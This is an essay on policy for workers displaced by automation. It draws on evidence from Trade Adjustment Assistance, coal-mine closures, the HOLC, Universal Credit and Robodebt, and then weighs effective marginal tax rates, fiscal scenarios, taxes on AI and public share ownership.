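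The effect of the training is hard to measure because people with a good job offer have little reason to enrol. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) gets round this by comparing similar groups of workers who received different decisions by chance. Their petitions went more or less at random to investigators, some of whom approved far more than others. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers the programme had turned down. In the worst-hit regions, they were also more likely to change industry and to move somewhere with better prospects.

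The yearly gain shrank over the decade and had disappeared by the end. The new skills may have gone out of date, in which case people would need to train again in mid-career. Alternatively, the workers who were turned down may have gradually found better jobs, so the training sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. The first explanation is more worrying if AI changes jobs quickly, because a two-year course could prepare someone for work that software then takes over.

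An earlier evaluation for the Labor Department was much less favourable. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. In the fourth year, participants still earned about $3,300 less. Matching can't account for things only the workers knew, such as whether a former employer was likely to call them back, and four years is a short time to judge training that can take two. Hyman's study deals with the first problem and covers a longer period, so it deserves more weight.

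### Coal mines in Britain and Germany

Britain closed most of its coal mines quickly in the 1980s and early 1990s, after a year-long strike. FREE Policy Briefs' *The Cost of Climate Change Policy* (2022) reports that pay fell by 40% for displaced miners who found other work, and that the losses were still significant 15 years later. The 40% fall is close to the example borrower's 43%. The former coalfields still have fewer jobs per resident, worse health and higher unemployment than the country as a whole.

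Germany's Ruhr region made the same change over decades. In 2007 the coal companies, the unions and the government agreed on how to close the remaining mines, which employed about 24,000 people there. World Resources Institute's *Germany* reports that miners gave up pay rises and shared shifts to avoid layoffs, and that those with at least 20 years' service could retire early. The last mine closed in 2018.

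The German approach did less social damage, but it was expensive. The German parliament put the cost of the 2006 to 2018 phase at €38 billion, or around €1.2 million for each of the roughly 32,000 miners in the country in 2007. Much of the money kept unprofitable mines running until their workers were old enough to leave.

Early retirement is also a poor model for a 35-year-old, and it may be inefficient even for older workers. Germany has set aside €5 billion so that workers affected by its current coal phase-out can retire at 58 on a full pension. *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (von Lampe, 2024) reports that researchers who examined real careers concluded it would be much more efficient to encourage people to change jobs.

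The comparison between the two countries is not controlled. The Ruhr had a long time to attract other employers, and retired miners have no new wage to compare with their old one.

### The Home Owners' Loan Corporation

Before the 1930s many American mortgages lasted only a few years and required only interest payments, with the whole debt due at the end. Borrowers usually took out a new loan to repay it. When new loans became scarce in the Depression, even people who had never missed a payment could lose their homes. In 1933 lenders were foreclosing on nearly a thousand homes a day.

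Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 to buy distressed mortgages from lenders and replace them with new loans. *An HOLC Primer* (Fishback, Rose and Snowden, 2013) reports that the HOLC accepted 54% of applications and refinanced 1,017,821 mortgages by 1936, about a fifth of all home mortgages. The loans totalled $3.1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each.

The new loans had lower interest rates and lasted 15 years, and each payment covered some of the principal as well as the interest, according to Financial History (2015). In 1939 Congress allowed terms of up to 25 years. On a $3,000 debt, with illustrative interest rates, the payments would look like this:

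| Loan | Monthly payment | Due at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Old interest-only loan at 6% | $15 | $3,000 |
| HOLC loan at 5% over 15 years | $24 | $0 |
| HOLC loan at 5% over 25 years | $18 | $0 |

The monthly payment could therefore go up, but the borrower no longer had to find $3,000 at once. The corporation rarely forgave much principal, and evidence from mortgage relief after 2008 suggests that this was a sensible way to save money.

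The HOLC was patient with people who fell behind, but still had to foreclose on 20% of its loans. According to Freakonomics (2012), it showed a small surplus when it closed in 1951, or a loss of about 2% of its lending once the government's borrowing costs are included. The help was worth much more to homeowners and lenders than the government lost, perhaps 12% to 22% of the loans' value, because no private lender would have taken the same risk so cheaply.

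A fifth of today's mortgage debt is about $2.6 trillion. A 2% loss on that would be $53 billion, and a loss of 12% to 22% would be $320 billion to $580 billion. The 2% figure would be optimistic for automation, because the HOLC's borrowers benefited from a recovery and then a wartime boom. Permanent relief for the example borrower would cost about a third of the loan.

The HOLC's reputation for racial discrimination comes from maps that marked most Black neighbourhoods in red as the riskiest places to lend, but it made most of its loans before it drew them. Fishback and other economic historians later found that it had lent widely in those neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners. The FHA, founded in 1934, largely refused to insure loans in those neighbourhoods and had its own methods for excluding them. The HOLC maps may still have done harm, as economists at the Chicago Fed found lower home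 ownership for decades on the worse-rated side of the lines.

The FHA made long loans with equal monthly payments the national standard, and their terms later grew to 30 years. These loans protect borrowers from having to refinance at a bad time, but not from a fall in pay.

### Do rescue programmes keep people out of work?

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (2026) that past programmes did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else. They warn that expanding such programmes in response to AI could idle "tens of millions of workers".

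Gramm and Solon say that Trade Adjustment Assistance did not improve earnings and that people outside it found work faster. The Labor Department's evaluation supports both points. But people on a training course take longer to start a job, and Hyman, using a stronger test, found a large gain in earnings over ten years. The programme was also too small to have kept many people out of work. By Gramm and Solon's own figures, it helped just over five million people in about 60 years, or roughly 7,000 a month, while 5.1 million Americans a month have left or lost a job since 2000.

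Longer unemployment benefits lengthen unemployment, but by far too little to leave twenty million workers idle, which would be about 12% of the labour force. Rothstein estimated that the long extensions after 2008 raised the unemployment rate by at most half a percentage point, which would be about 850,000 people today.

They also point out that the share of able-bodied people in the poorest fifth who work or look for work fell from 68% in 1967 to 36%, while welfare spending rose. But people who stop working for any reason tend to fall into the poorest fifth, and as more households gained a second earner, households with no earner became more concentrated there. The share could have fallen a long way even if benefits had changed nobody's behaviour. In the OpenResearch trial, $1,000 a month reduced employment by 4 percentage points, compared with the 32-point fall in the poorest fifth.

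Their worry is better founded when people have to stop working to get help. The transfers that grew most in towns exposed to Chinese imports had this condition, and Autor and colleagues think they may partly explain why employment stayed low. Early retirement in the Ruhr openly paid people to leave work. By contrast, wage insurance and the retraining Hyman studied raised employment.

Gramm and Solon would rather have the government use AI to match unemployed people with jobs and train them individually, with a compulsory work requirement. Better matching could help someone in a city with plenty of vacancies but can't do much in a town where other industries aren't hiring. The China study also counts against their view that the American economy moves displaced workers efficiently into better jobs. Other jobs didn't replace most of the factory jobs lost in the exposed areas, even though public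 help there was small.

### When support worked

No study has tested the features of these programmes one at a time, so any list of what made them work involves some judgement. Most of the evidence for acting quickly comes from the harm done by delay. The HOLC began lending four years after the 1929 crash, when many families had already lost their homes. Trade Adjustment Assistance could not start until an investigation had finished. The telephone companies had years of warning and asked local businesses to hire their operators, but older operators still ended up worse off, so notice alone is not enough.

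Simple eligibility rules matter at least as much. People in towns hit by imports could get Social Security and Medicare without proving that they had lost their jobs because of trade, although those too young to retire generally had to show they were too ill to work. The Ruhr agreement could cover miners by length of service, which the companies already had on record. If workers who lose their jobs to AI must each prove the cause of the layoff to get help, the programme would probably reach few of them, as trade aid did.

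Support also has to be large enough for the loss. Transfers that replace a tenth of a town's lost income won't keep many mortgages up to date, while €1.2 million per miner is far more than any government could afford for a large occupation. The $50,000 gain that Hyman found is between these extremes, and is significant compared with the $118,000 or more that the example borrower could lose over 20 years.

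The best evidence concerns whether people could move to another kind of work nearby or to another town. When telephone switchboards were automated, young women moved into office and restaurant work, except where the Depression had stopped employers hiring. Areas with many graduates adjusted to competition from Chinese imports partly because people moved away.

Homeowners find it harder to leave, because the imports that put people out of work also pushed down local house prices. If the example borrower's $330,000 house lost 15% of its value, selling it would leave them about $20,000 short of paying off the mortgage before fees, even if they had never missed a payment. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered a modest relocation allowance, but it didn't cover this kind of shortfall. A displaced worker with a good job offer in another city might need that $20,000 more than another year of benefits.

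## Measuring irregular income and overlapping programmes

Any payment that follows income depends on a record of what the household earned last month. The Ruhr coal companies already had the records they needed, but few governments have records as good. Governments can use last year's tax return, employers' payroll reports or the household's own statement.

| Source | How soon it reflects a layoff | Accuracy | Work for the household |
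|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's tax return | Up to two years later | Good for the year as a whole, with no monthly detail | Almost none |
| Monthly payroll reports | Within a month or two | Good for employees, though pay dates can distort it; omits the self-employed | Almost none |
| The household's own report | At once | Depends on honesty and good records | A form at every change |

### A student loan payment based on an old salary

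The Repayment Assistance Plan (RAP) normally uses the income on a borrower's latest tax return. The Education Department sets the payment for 12 months and checks income again when three payments remain, under the federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Income-driven repayment plans*.

Suppose the example borrower starts a 12-month period on RAP in January 2027 and loses the $84,000 job at the end of that month. The department based the 2027 payments on the 2025 return. When it checks again in the autumn, the latest return is for 2026, which also shows $84,000, so the old salary sets the 2028 payments too. If the borrower is out of work for six months and then takes the $48,000 job, the payments compare like this:

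| | Payment using tax returns | Payment using current income |
|---|---|---|
| February to July 2027, no job | $560 a month | $10 a month |
| August 2027 to December 2028, new job | $560 a month | $160 a month |
| Total over 23 months | $12,880 | $2,780 |

Some of the extra $10,100 would reduce the debt, so the borrower wouldn't lose all of it. But $560 is 47% of Florida's monthly unemployment benefit.

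The borrower can avoid this by asking for a new calculation. On the application form, hosted on OMB.report, people with no taxable income can say so without sending documents. The department then pauses payments while it works out the new amount, and a new 12-month period begins with the payment set at $10.

But three months before that period ends, the latest tax return would still be the one for 2026. Unless the borrower sent proof again, the payment could go back to $560 in early 2028. Borrowers who neither share their tax data nor send documents owe what they would have paid on a ten-year schedule, which is $464 in this case.

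### Universal Credit and pay dates

British employers report to the tax authority each time they pay someone. The government uses these reports to calculate Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, which goes to 6.3 million families (Waters, 2026, *Universal credit review*). Each family's month-long assessment period starts on the date of its first claim. The government adds up the pay that arrived during the period and pays the benefit about a week after the period ends.

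The benefit falls by 55p for each extra £1 of earnings. Parents and people whose health limits their work can earn a set amount, the work allowance, before the benefit starts to fall.

Monthly assessment has advantages. Clegg, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Listen and learn*, point out that the older tax credits relied on estimates of annual income and overpaid families by £1.5 billion in 2012–13. Universal Credit also smooths income. Johnson, Ghelani and colleagues (2025), in *Cheques and imbalances*, followed more than 70,000 households for a year. Among those in work, earnings changed by an average of £161 a month, and Universal Credit reduced the change in income to £73. Deductions for debts and penalties raised it again to £111.

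The calculation went wrong for people whose pay day fell at the edge of their assessment period. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes the cases of four working mothers who took the government to court over this. One of them, Danielle Johnson, earned £472 a month serving school dinners. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month, and her assessment period started on the last day of the month. When that day fell on a weekend, she was paid early, so one assessment period included two months' wages and the next included none.

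Johnson received about £750 in Universal Credit when a period contained one wage, about £480 when it contained two and over £900 when it contained none. These swings left her worse off overall because she couldn't use the work allowance in a period without wages. In 2018 the allowance was £192 and the withdrawal rate was 63%, so each empty period cost her £121. A claimant with her dates had four such periods that year, a loss of £484. Johnson estimated the loss at about £500 a year.

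Another claimant, Erin Barrett, fell £1,800 behind on her rent. A third, Claire Woods, turned down a promotion because two payments of the higher wage in one period would have left her with no benefit that month.

The government replied that its computer system had already cost £1.3 billion and needed another £1 billion, and that an exception would mean rebuilding the calculator. In June 2020 the judges accepted that the regulations, as written, required officials to count pay when it arrived. But they ruled unanimously that it was irrational not to make an exception for such a predictable problem, which may have affected 85,000 claimants.

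Since November 2020, when two wages fall in the same Universal Credit assessment period, officials have been able to move one of them into another period, according to Osborne's *UC and 'double payment' of wages*. In a 2026 written answer to Parliament, *Universal Credit*, the minister Stephen Timms said that software now corrects most of the affected awards automatically.

The change covers only people paid monthly, and MoneySavingExpert (2020) noted at the time that it wouldn't help weekly or fortnightly workers. About 10% of employees on Universal Credit are paid every four weeks, according to Waters, so once a year two pay packets fall in one assessment period. Citizens Advice's *A better fit* describes a couple whose award was about to drop from £900 to £100 for this reason.

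People whose hours vary can also lose money. In a Citizens Advice example, a parent with a work allowance of £411 who earns £410 in each of two months keeps the full benefit. A parent who earns £610 and then £210 has the same total pay but loses £109 of benefit. Support can also arrive late. If wages arrive just after an assessment period ends, the benefit that should top them up comes almost a month later, possibly alongside another small pay packet.

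### Robodebt

Australia had problems when it used annual income to check a fortnightly benefit. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government took people's annual pay figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over the year. Software compared the results with the earnings people had declared each fortnight, according to LSJ, a lawyers' magazine. If the two differed, the government wrote to the person, who then had to show that they owed nothing.

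Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and received benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no earnings. The tax office would record A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. That average would make it look as if the student had hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

*Accountability and justice* estimates that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

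Tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging while the scheme was still running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts calculated by averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2023 the commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

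Annual income is a reasonable basis for an annual tax bill, but it doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Officials could at most have used it to choose which cases to investigate. Using it as proof of fortnightly earnings put the burden of disproving them on people who might no longer have had payslips from years earlier.

### Taking people at their word

Self-reporting avoids both the delay and the averaging. Mark Calabria, who headed the federal agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac when the pandemic began, told mortgage servicers just to ask borrowers whether Covid had caused them financial hardship. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he explains that the previous year's tax returns would have been useless after the sudden job losses.

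About 8 million homeowners paused their mortgage payments during the pandemic, and Calabria saw no abuse among borrowers with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. These borrowers certified their own hardship, but they had little reason to lie because they would have to make up the missed payments. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance also let people certify their own eligibility, but they could keep the money, and fraud was a serious problem. Self-reporting therefore looks best suited to the first few months of help, where households must repay the money or officials can soon check their claims against payroll records.

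### Keeping 25 cents of an extra dollar

Even when income is measured perfectly, several income-linked programmes can together raise the effective marginal rate so high that a worker loses most of a pay rise. This rate is the share of an extra dollar lost to taxes, loan payments and withdrawn benefits.

Suppose the example borrower, in the $48,000 job, is on RAP, has a mortgage payment capped at 31% of pay, and receives a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month that shrinks by 20 cents for each dollar earned. Also suppose that all the rules count only earnings and adjust immediately. Florida has no state income tax. The table shows what happens to a raise of $1,000 a year from $48,000 and from $49,500.

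| | Raise from $48,000 to $49,000 | Raise from $49,500 to $50,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax (7.65%) | $77 | $77 |
| Federal income tax (12%) | $120 | $120 |
| Higher RAP payments | $40 | $545 |
| Higher mortgage payments | $310 | $310 |
| Smaller guaranteed income | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $747 | $1,252 |
| Effective marginal rate | 75% | 125% |

The rate passes 100% in the last column because RAP's step at $50,000 adds $500 to the yearly bill at once. The borrower keeps about 24 cents of each additional dollar, so they need a raise of more than $2,050 to come out ahead, about four times what the step alone would require.

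Taking the job in the first place also leaves the borrower only about $1,200 a month better off, although gross pay is $4,000 a month. Tax, both loan payments and the smaller guaranteed income account for the difference. With no earnings, the borrower receives $1,000 a month and owes $10 on the student loan and nothing on the mortgage.

### How much would people cut back?

Calabria argues that HAMP, the mortgage relief programme that followed the 2008 crash, added a 31% tax on each extra dollar earned by capping payments at 31% of income. He cites calculations by Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, that the implied rate could exceed 100% when people lost eligibility, and came close to 400% in some unusual cases. Mulligan concluded that the expansion of means-tested aid was the main reason for the weak jobs recovery. Calabria also suspects that the relief discouraged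 people from moving to places with more jobs. In 2010 unemployment was almost 15% in Nevada but 3.9% in North Dakota.

The incentive problem is real, but the claim about the whole recovery goes too far. HAMP servicers generally set the new payment once, based on income when the homeowner applied, and kept it for five years. Homeowners therefore had a reason to hold down their earnings before applying, but a later raise didn't increase the payment. Fewer than two million homeowners got permanent relief, in a recession that eliminated almost nine million jobs. Mulligan's rates also measure the incentive to work less, not how much less people worked.

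If a lender adds the unpaid part of a mortgage payment to the debt, paying more today leaves a smaller debt later. The 31% is therefore a full tax only if someone forgives the unpaid part. De Silva's Australian student borrowers seem to have responded to the same distinction, since those who might never finish repaying did the most to stay below the repayment threshold, but the overall response was modest.

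American wage insurance raised employment despite a high effective marginal rate, which is another reason to be cautious about large effects. But it paid only people who had found a job, whereas the borrower in the table would get the most help while out of work. No study has measured how people respond to the borrower's combination of programmes over several years.

### What the remedies would cost

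**One combined rate.** Britain merged six benefits into Universal Credit partly so that people would not lose several benefits at once as their earnings rose, but it left out council tax support, which helps with local tax bills. Waters reports that a claimant who earns another £100 often loses £55 of Universal Credit and £9 of council tax support, and that some lose more than the extra they earn. He recommends merging the two.

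In the United States, one agency could cap the combined share of a raise that the programmes take. This would prevent rates above 100%, but mortgage lenders would have to share data with the agency, and some programme would have to collect less. If the guaranteed income shrank by 10 cents per extra dollar earned instead of 20, the borrower's combined rate would fall from 75% to 65%. The government would pay $4,800 more a year for this borrower alone, and the income limit for receiving any payment would rise from $60,000 to $120,000.

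Clegg and colleagues propose letting self-employed people on Universal Credit choose to have their income assessed over a rolling three-month period. They estimate that this would cost £1 million to £10 million to set up and less than £100 million a year in benefits. Letting employees choose four-weekly assessment would cost an estimated £40 million to £100 million to set up, plus up to a similar amount each year.

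Averaging would delay help when a household's income fell. If the borrower lost the $7,000-a-month job, a guaranteed income based on a three-month average would pay $67 in the first month, $533 in the second and $1,000 in the third. Without averaging, it would pay $1,000 each month. Basing payments on the lower of the current month's income and the average would avoid this delay, but the government would pay an extra $800 when the borrower started the $48,000 job.

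The cheapest way to give people notice before their payments rise is to send them a message. Clegg and colleagues estimate that warning Universal Credit claimants about an unusually small payment would cost £1 million to £10 million, with no increase in benefits. Delaying the rise helps more. RAP already does this, because a borrower who reports a layoff owes $10 a month for a year even if they find work after six months. That delay is worth $900 to the example borrower. The same delay on the mortgage cap would be worth $7,440, which someone would have to lend or give. During the delay, the borrower's effective marginal rate would be about 40%.

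Calabria's pandemic relief was similar in that borrowers could keep their payment pause after going back to work. A fixed period of relief doesn't penalise people for earning more, but it continues for those whose incomes have already recovered.

A flat grant of $1,000 a month to every adult, with no income test, would cut the borrower's rate from 75% to 55%. Paying it to roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. If a 20% tax on earnings paid for it, the borrower's rate would return to 75%, and the government would still have to measure everyone's earnings to collect the tax.

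## Who pays, and how funding affects the incentive to automate

Both the cost of supporting displaced workers and the tax revenue available to pay for it depend on how far automation goes. Because nobody knows how far that will be, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through four scenarios in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* without saying which is most likely.

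### Four scenarios for the federal budget

The analysis starts from an official projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. It then assumes faster productivity growth (growth in what the economy makes from the same labour and capital) and no change to tax and spending laws.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
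|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | No change | Everyone, in proportion | 136% of GDP |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | No change | The top fifth | 126% |
| Jobs lost, new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% fewer | The top fifth | About 126% |
| Permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% fewer | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

Debt ends up lower than projected in every scenario, including the one with mass displacement. Inequality slightly improves the budget, because the top fifth pay 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households. The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but reduces debt no further, because all its extra income goes to capital, and the three economists expect the government to tax that income at only about 15%. If the top fifth received some of it as pay, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49.

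Spending these gains in advance would be unwise. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, but Congress has usually kept most kinds of spending roughly level as a share of GDP. The job-loss scenarios also assume that other workers or new machines replace all the lost labour, and they leave out the cost of any new help.

In the third scenario, about 3 million more people are out of work at any given time, and roughly half of them have stopped looking. Unemployment insurance requires a job search, so it would not reach that half.

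Each scenario adds to the policies suggested for the one before. Under shared growth, the main question is whether benefits and services should keep pace with incomes. The inequality scenario adds wider means-tested benefits or free public services, and the job-loss scenario adds unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training. Only the fourth scenario includes public jobs, earlier retirement, a UBI, higher taxes on capital and public ownership of companies.

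Dynan and colleagues suggest starting now, on a small scale, with a modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance and public purchases of shares, since both would be useful in several scenarios. Congress could also write triggers into law, such as a level of unemployment or capital's share of national income. The case for the adjustment programme is stronger, because trade and technology will displace people even if AI disappoints. Buying shares with borrowed money is a bet that they will return more than the government pays in interest.

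### Gross cost and net cost

A grant of $15,000 a year to every American, children included, would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues. That nearly equals all federal spending apart from defence and interest. But the same people would receive the grant and pay the taxes for it, so the net amount redistributed would be smaller than the gross cost.

Suppose a village has five adults, who each receive $12,000 a year, and a 20% tax on earnings pays for it.

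| Earnings | Grant | Tax | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $24,000 | $12,000 | $4,800 | +$7,200 |
| $48,000 | $12,000 | $9,600 | +$2,400 |
| $84,000 | $12,000 | $16,800 | −$4,800 |
| $144,000 | $12,000 | $28,800 | −$16,800 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but only $21,600 moves from the two better-paid villagers to the other three. A negative income tax with the same grant and a 20% withdrawal rate, funded by a 20% tax on earnings above $60,000, would leave everyone with the same income, but its budget would be $21,600 instead of $60,000.

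The United States has a larger share of adults without earnings than this village. Of its 270 million adults, about 107 million have no job, many of them retired, and full grants for them would cost $1.3 trillion. If another 90 million earn less than $60,000, and their average is $30,000, partial grants would add $540 billion. The table compares these costs with rough costs for the narrower programmes.

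| Programme | Who it covers | Gross cost a year | Net cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal grant of $12,000 | All adults | $3.2 trillion | About $1.8 trillion |
| Guarantee of $12,000, shrinking by 20% of earnings | Adults earning under $60,000 | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| The same guarantee without retired people | As above, minus about 50 million retirees | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
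| Wider unemployment insurance | Everyone looking for work | About $87 billion | Somewhat less, as benefits are taxable |
| Wage insurance | One million people a year, at the old US average payout | $5.6 billion | Less, if they return to work sooner |

The unemployment insurance figure assumes $250 a week for the roughly 5 million unemployed people who now get no regular benefit, and an extra $240 a week for the 1.8 million who do. Fewer people would actually claim it. The guarantee counts only each adult's own earnings, so it would pay the full $12,000 to a millionaire's spouse who didn't work. Basing it on household income would cut the cost.

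Net cost is also incomplete, because it leaves out how the tax affects work. In the village, everyone loses 20 cents of each extra dollar they earn, and if people worked less as a result, the tax would raise less than $60,000. The gap between the programmes is still very large, since wage insurance for a million people costs about as much as the universal grant pays out in 15 hours.

### A tax base made of wages

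Payroll taxes are the traditional way to fund social insurance, and they work best when most income is wages. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of all income earned in the US economy (gross domestic income), a smaller share than around 1970. The decline began long before software could do office work, so it is poor evidence that AI is displacing workers, but it means the payroll tax base was already shrinking relative to the economy.

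If another $100 billion moved from wages to profits, Social Security could lose up to $12.4 billion in payroll taxes and would collect nothing directly from the profits. If the wages had gone to people in the top fifth, total federal revenue would fall by about $10.9 billion, using average tax rates of 25.9% for that group and 15% for profits. Florida would stop collecting unemployment insurance tax on each lost job just as the worker filed a claim.

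Taxing wages also makes people more expensive relative to software. An employer pays $6,426 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes on an $84,000 salary and owes no such tax on an AI subscription. Dynan and colleagues cite official estimates that new equipment bears an effective tax rate of about 6%. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists "labor-capital tax parity" as one option. Parity would remove part of the incentive to automate, and nobody would have to prove which jobs a machine had replaced.

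### Taxing capital, spending or AI

Higher taxes on capital income would raise the most money in the fourth scenario, where capital gets all the gains. But they would discourage some saving and investment, and owners can move capital abroad. Dynan and colleagues list conventional steps, such as raising the corporate tax rate and ending the rule that wipes out tax on capital gains when an owner dies. An annual federal wealth tax might not survive a constitutional challenge.

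A consumption tax reaches the owners of capital when they spend, and it discourages investment less. But it takes a larger share of income from poorer people, because they spend more of what they earn. With a 10% tax, someone who spends all of a $40,000 income pays 10% of it, while someone who spends $200,000 of a $1 million income pays 2%. Giving every adult $4,000 back would cancel the first person's tax and leave the second paying $16,000.

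Taxes on AI have drawn the most political interest this year. On August 7, three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax large AI companies on the "tokens" they sell, the small units of text that AI models process. Companies would pay 2% of the tokens' value or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would be higher when unemployment is above 5% (Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The revenue would fund jobs in housing, infrastructure and care.

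A 3% tax on $200 billion of AI sales would raise $6 billion, enough to pay for wage insurance for a million people but less than 0.2% of the universal grant. The rising rate also depends on national unemployment, which would barely change if one large occupation collapsed.

According to Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), critics of token taxes object that companies define their own tokens and that prices per token have fallen roughly 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be either far too high or trivial. The House bill avoids most of these problems by taxing value and revenue. Open-weight models are harder to tax because anyone can download and run them. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company running such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so officials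 would again have to work out why a job disappeared.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced on September 24, would tax AI use, digital advertising and AI firms' "excess profits", and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. Its fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would later repay (Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026)). On the rough figures above, $30 billion would cover the higher benefits for current claimants for about 16 months. Kelly's office gave no estimate of what the taxes would raise after that.

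Timing may be the biggest weakness of relying on AI companies' profits. In Jackson and Kanik's model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), an AI monopolist's profits are at first too small to compensate the workers whose wages fall, so the government also has to tax people whose pay AI raises, such as the engineers who build it. Profits become large enough only later, after many of the workers harmed early on have needed help.

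Where the AI's owners live also affects which taxes can reach their income. Wossnig simulates a country that imports its AI, with Britain in mind, and finds that corporate and token taxes largely miss the licence fees paid to foreign owners. A levy on AI sales made in the country, or on the fees as they leave it, does reach them. In the United States, where the owners live, progressive income and wealth taxes can reach the same money. Britain could therefore face layoffs like those in the United States without as large a tax base. The simulation depends heavily on its assumptions, but this point about location holds without it.

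### Owning part of the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. This would give the public a 50% stake, which would pay dividends to taxpayers and fund services.

If a public fund held $1 trillion of shares and paid out 4% a year, each US adult would get about $148 a year, close to what Alaska's dividend paid per month in 2019. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would take a fund of about $81 trillion, roughly two and a half times annual US output. Public ownership could not support displaced workers soon unless the shares rose many times in value.

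The fund would be useful as insurance because it would be worth most in the futures where AI firms captured the most income. Dynan and colleagues add that a later Congress would find it harder to give away shares than to cut a tax rate, and that companies have little reason to hide profits from their shareholders. But the government would have to define what counts as an AI company and decide whether to vote its shares. Much of the gain may also arise before a firm's shares trade publicly. If the AI boom ended in a crash, the dividends would shrink in the same recession that cost people their jobs.

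### The layoff trap

Funding can also affect how many jobs disappear. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which laid-off workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but its competitors bear most of the loss when that worker spends less. Every firm therefore automates more than would be best for the firms as a group.

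For each displaced worker, the industry loses:

lost sales = share of income spent in the industry × share of the wage not replaced × wage

Each firm compares its saving with its own slice of those lost sales:

- share of jobs each firm automates = (saving − lost sales ÷ number of firms) ÷ friction
- share that is best for all the firms = (saving − lost sales) ÷ friction

"Friction" measures how quickly each further job gets harder to automate. Suppose ten firms each pay $84,000 a worker, AI does the same job for 30% of that, and the friction is also $84,000. Suppose too, as in the paper's illustration, that workers spend half their income in the industry and that those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their lost wages.

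| Policy | Lost sales per displaced worker | Jobs firms automate | Best for the firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $29,400 | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal grant | $29,400 | 66.5% | 35% |
| Public payments that raise replaced income to 50% | $21,000 | 67.5% | 45% |
| Tax of $26,460 per automated job | $29,400 | 35% | 35% |

The universal grant doesn't change the firm's incentive to automate. Workers receive it whether or not they lose their jobs, so it raises sales by the same amount either way. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change the incentive either, since the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it.

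Publicly funded wage insurance shrinks excess automation from 31.5 to 22.5 percentage points, because each layoff does less damage. Firms automate slightly more under it, because they lose fewer sales with each layoff. Severance pay does restrain firms if they have to pay it themselves, because each automated job then saves them less. Severance of $16,800 a worker would raise the share of lost income replaced to 50% and cut the share of jobs that firms automate to 47.5%, though some excess would remain. Only the tax on automation eliminates the excess. Its revenue could pay for retraining, which would reduce the tax needed.

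The size of this effect in the real economy depends on how much of their pay laid-off workers replace and what share of their income workers spend in the industry. Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost about 25% of their earnings in the long term, so they replaced about 75% of their pay, not 30%. At 75%, the excess falls from 31.5 points to about 11. The share of income spent in the industry matters even more. For example, if workers spend 3% of their income on insurance and insurers lay off their claims staff, the excess is about two points.

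Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modelling a single industry understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. That is right, but then owners' spending and investment must also count across all industries. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. Letting them spend reduces the excess automation, and if they spend enough of the savings, it disappears. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when demand weakens. The two economists accept that displacement has not yet been large enough to test the model's distinctive prediction, that profits fall in industries with mass layoffs.

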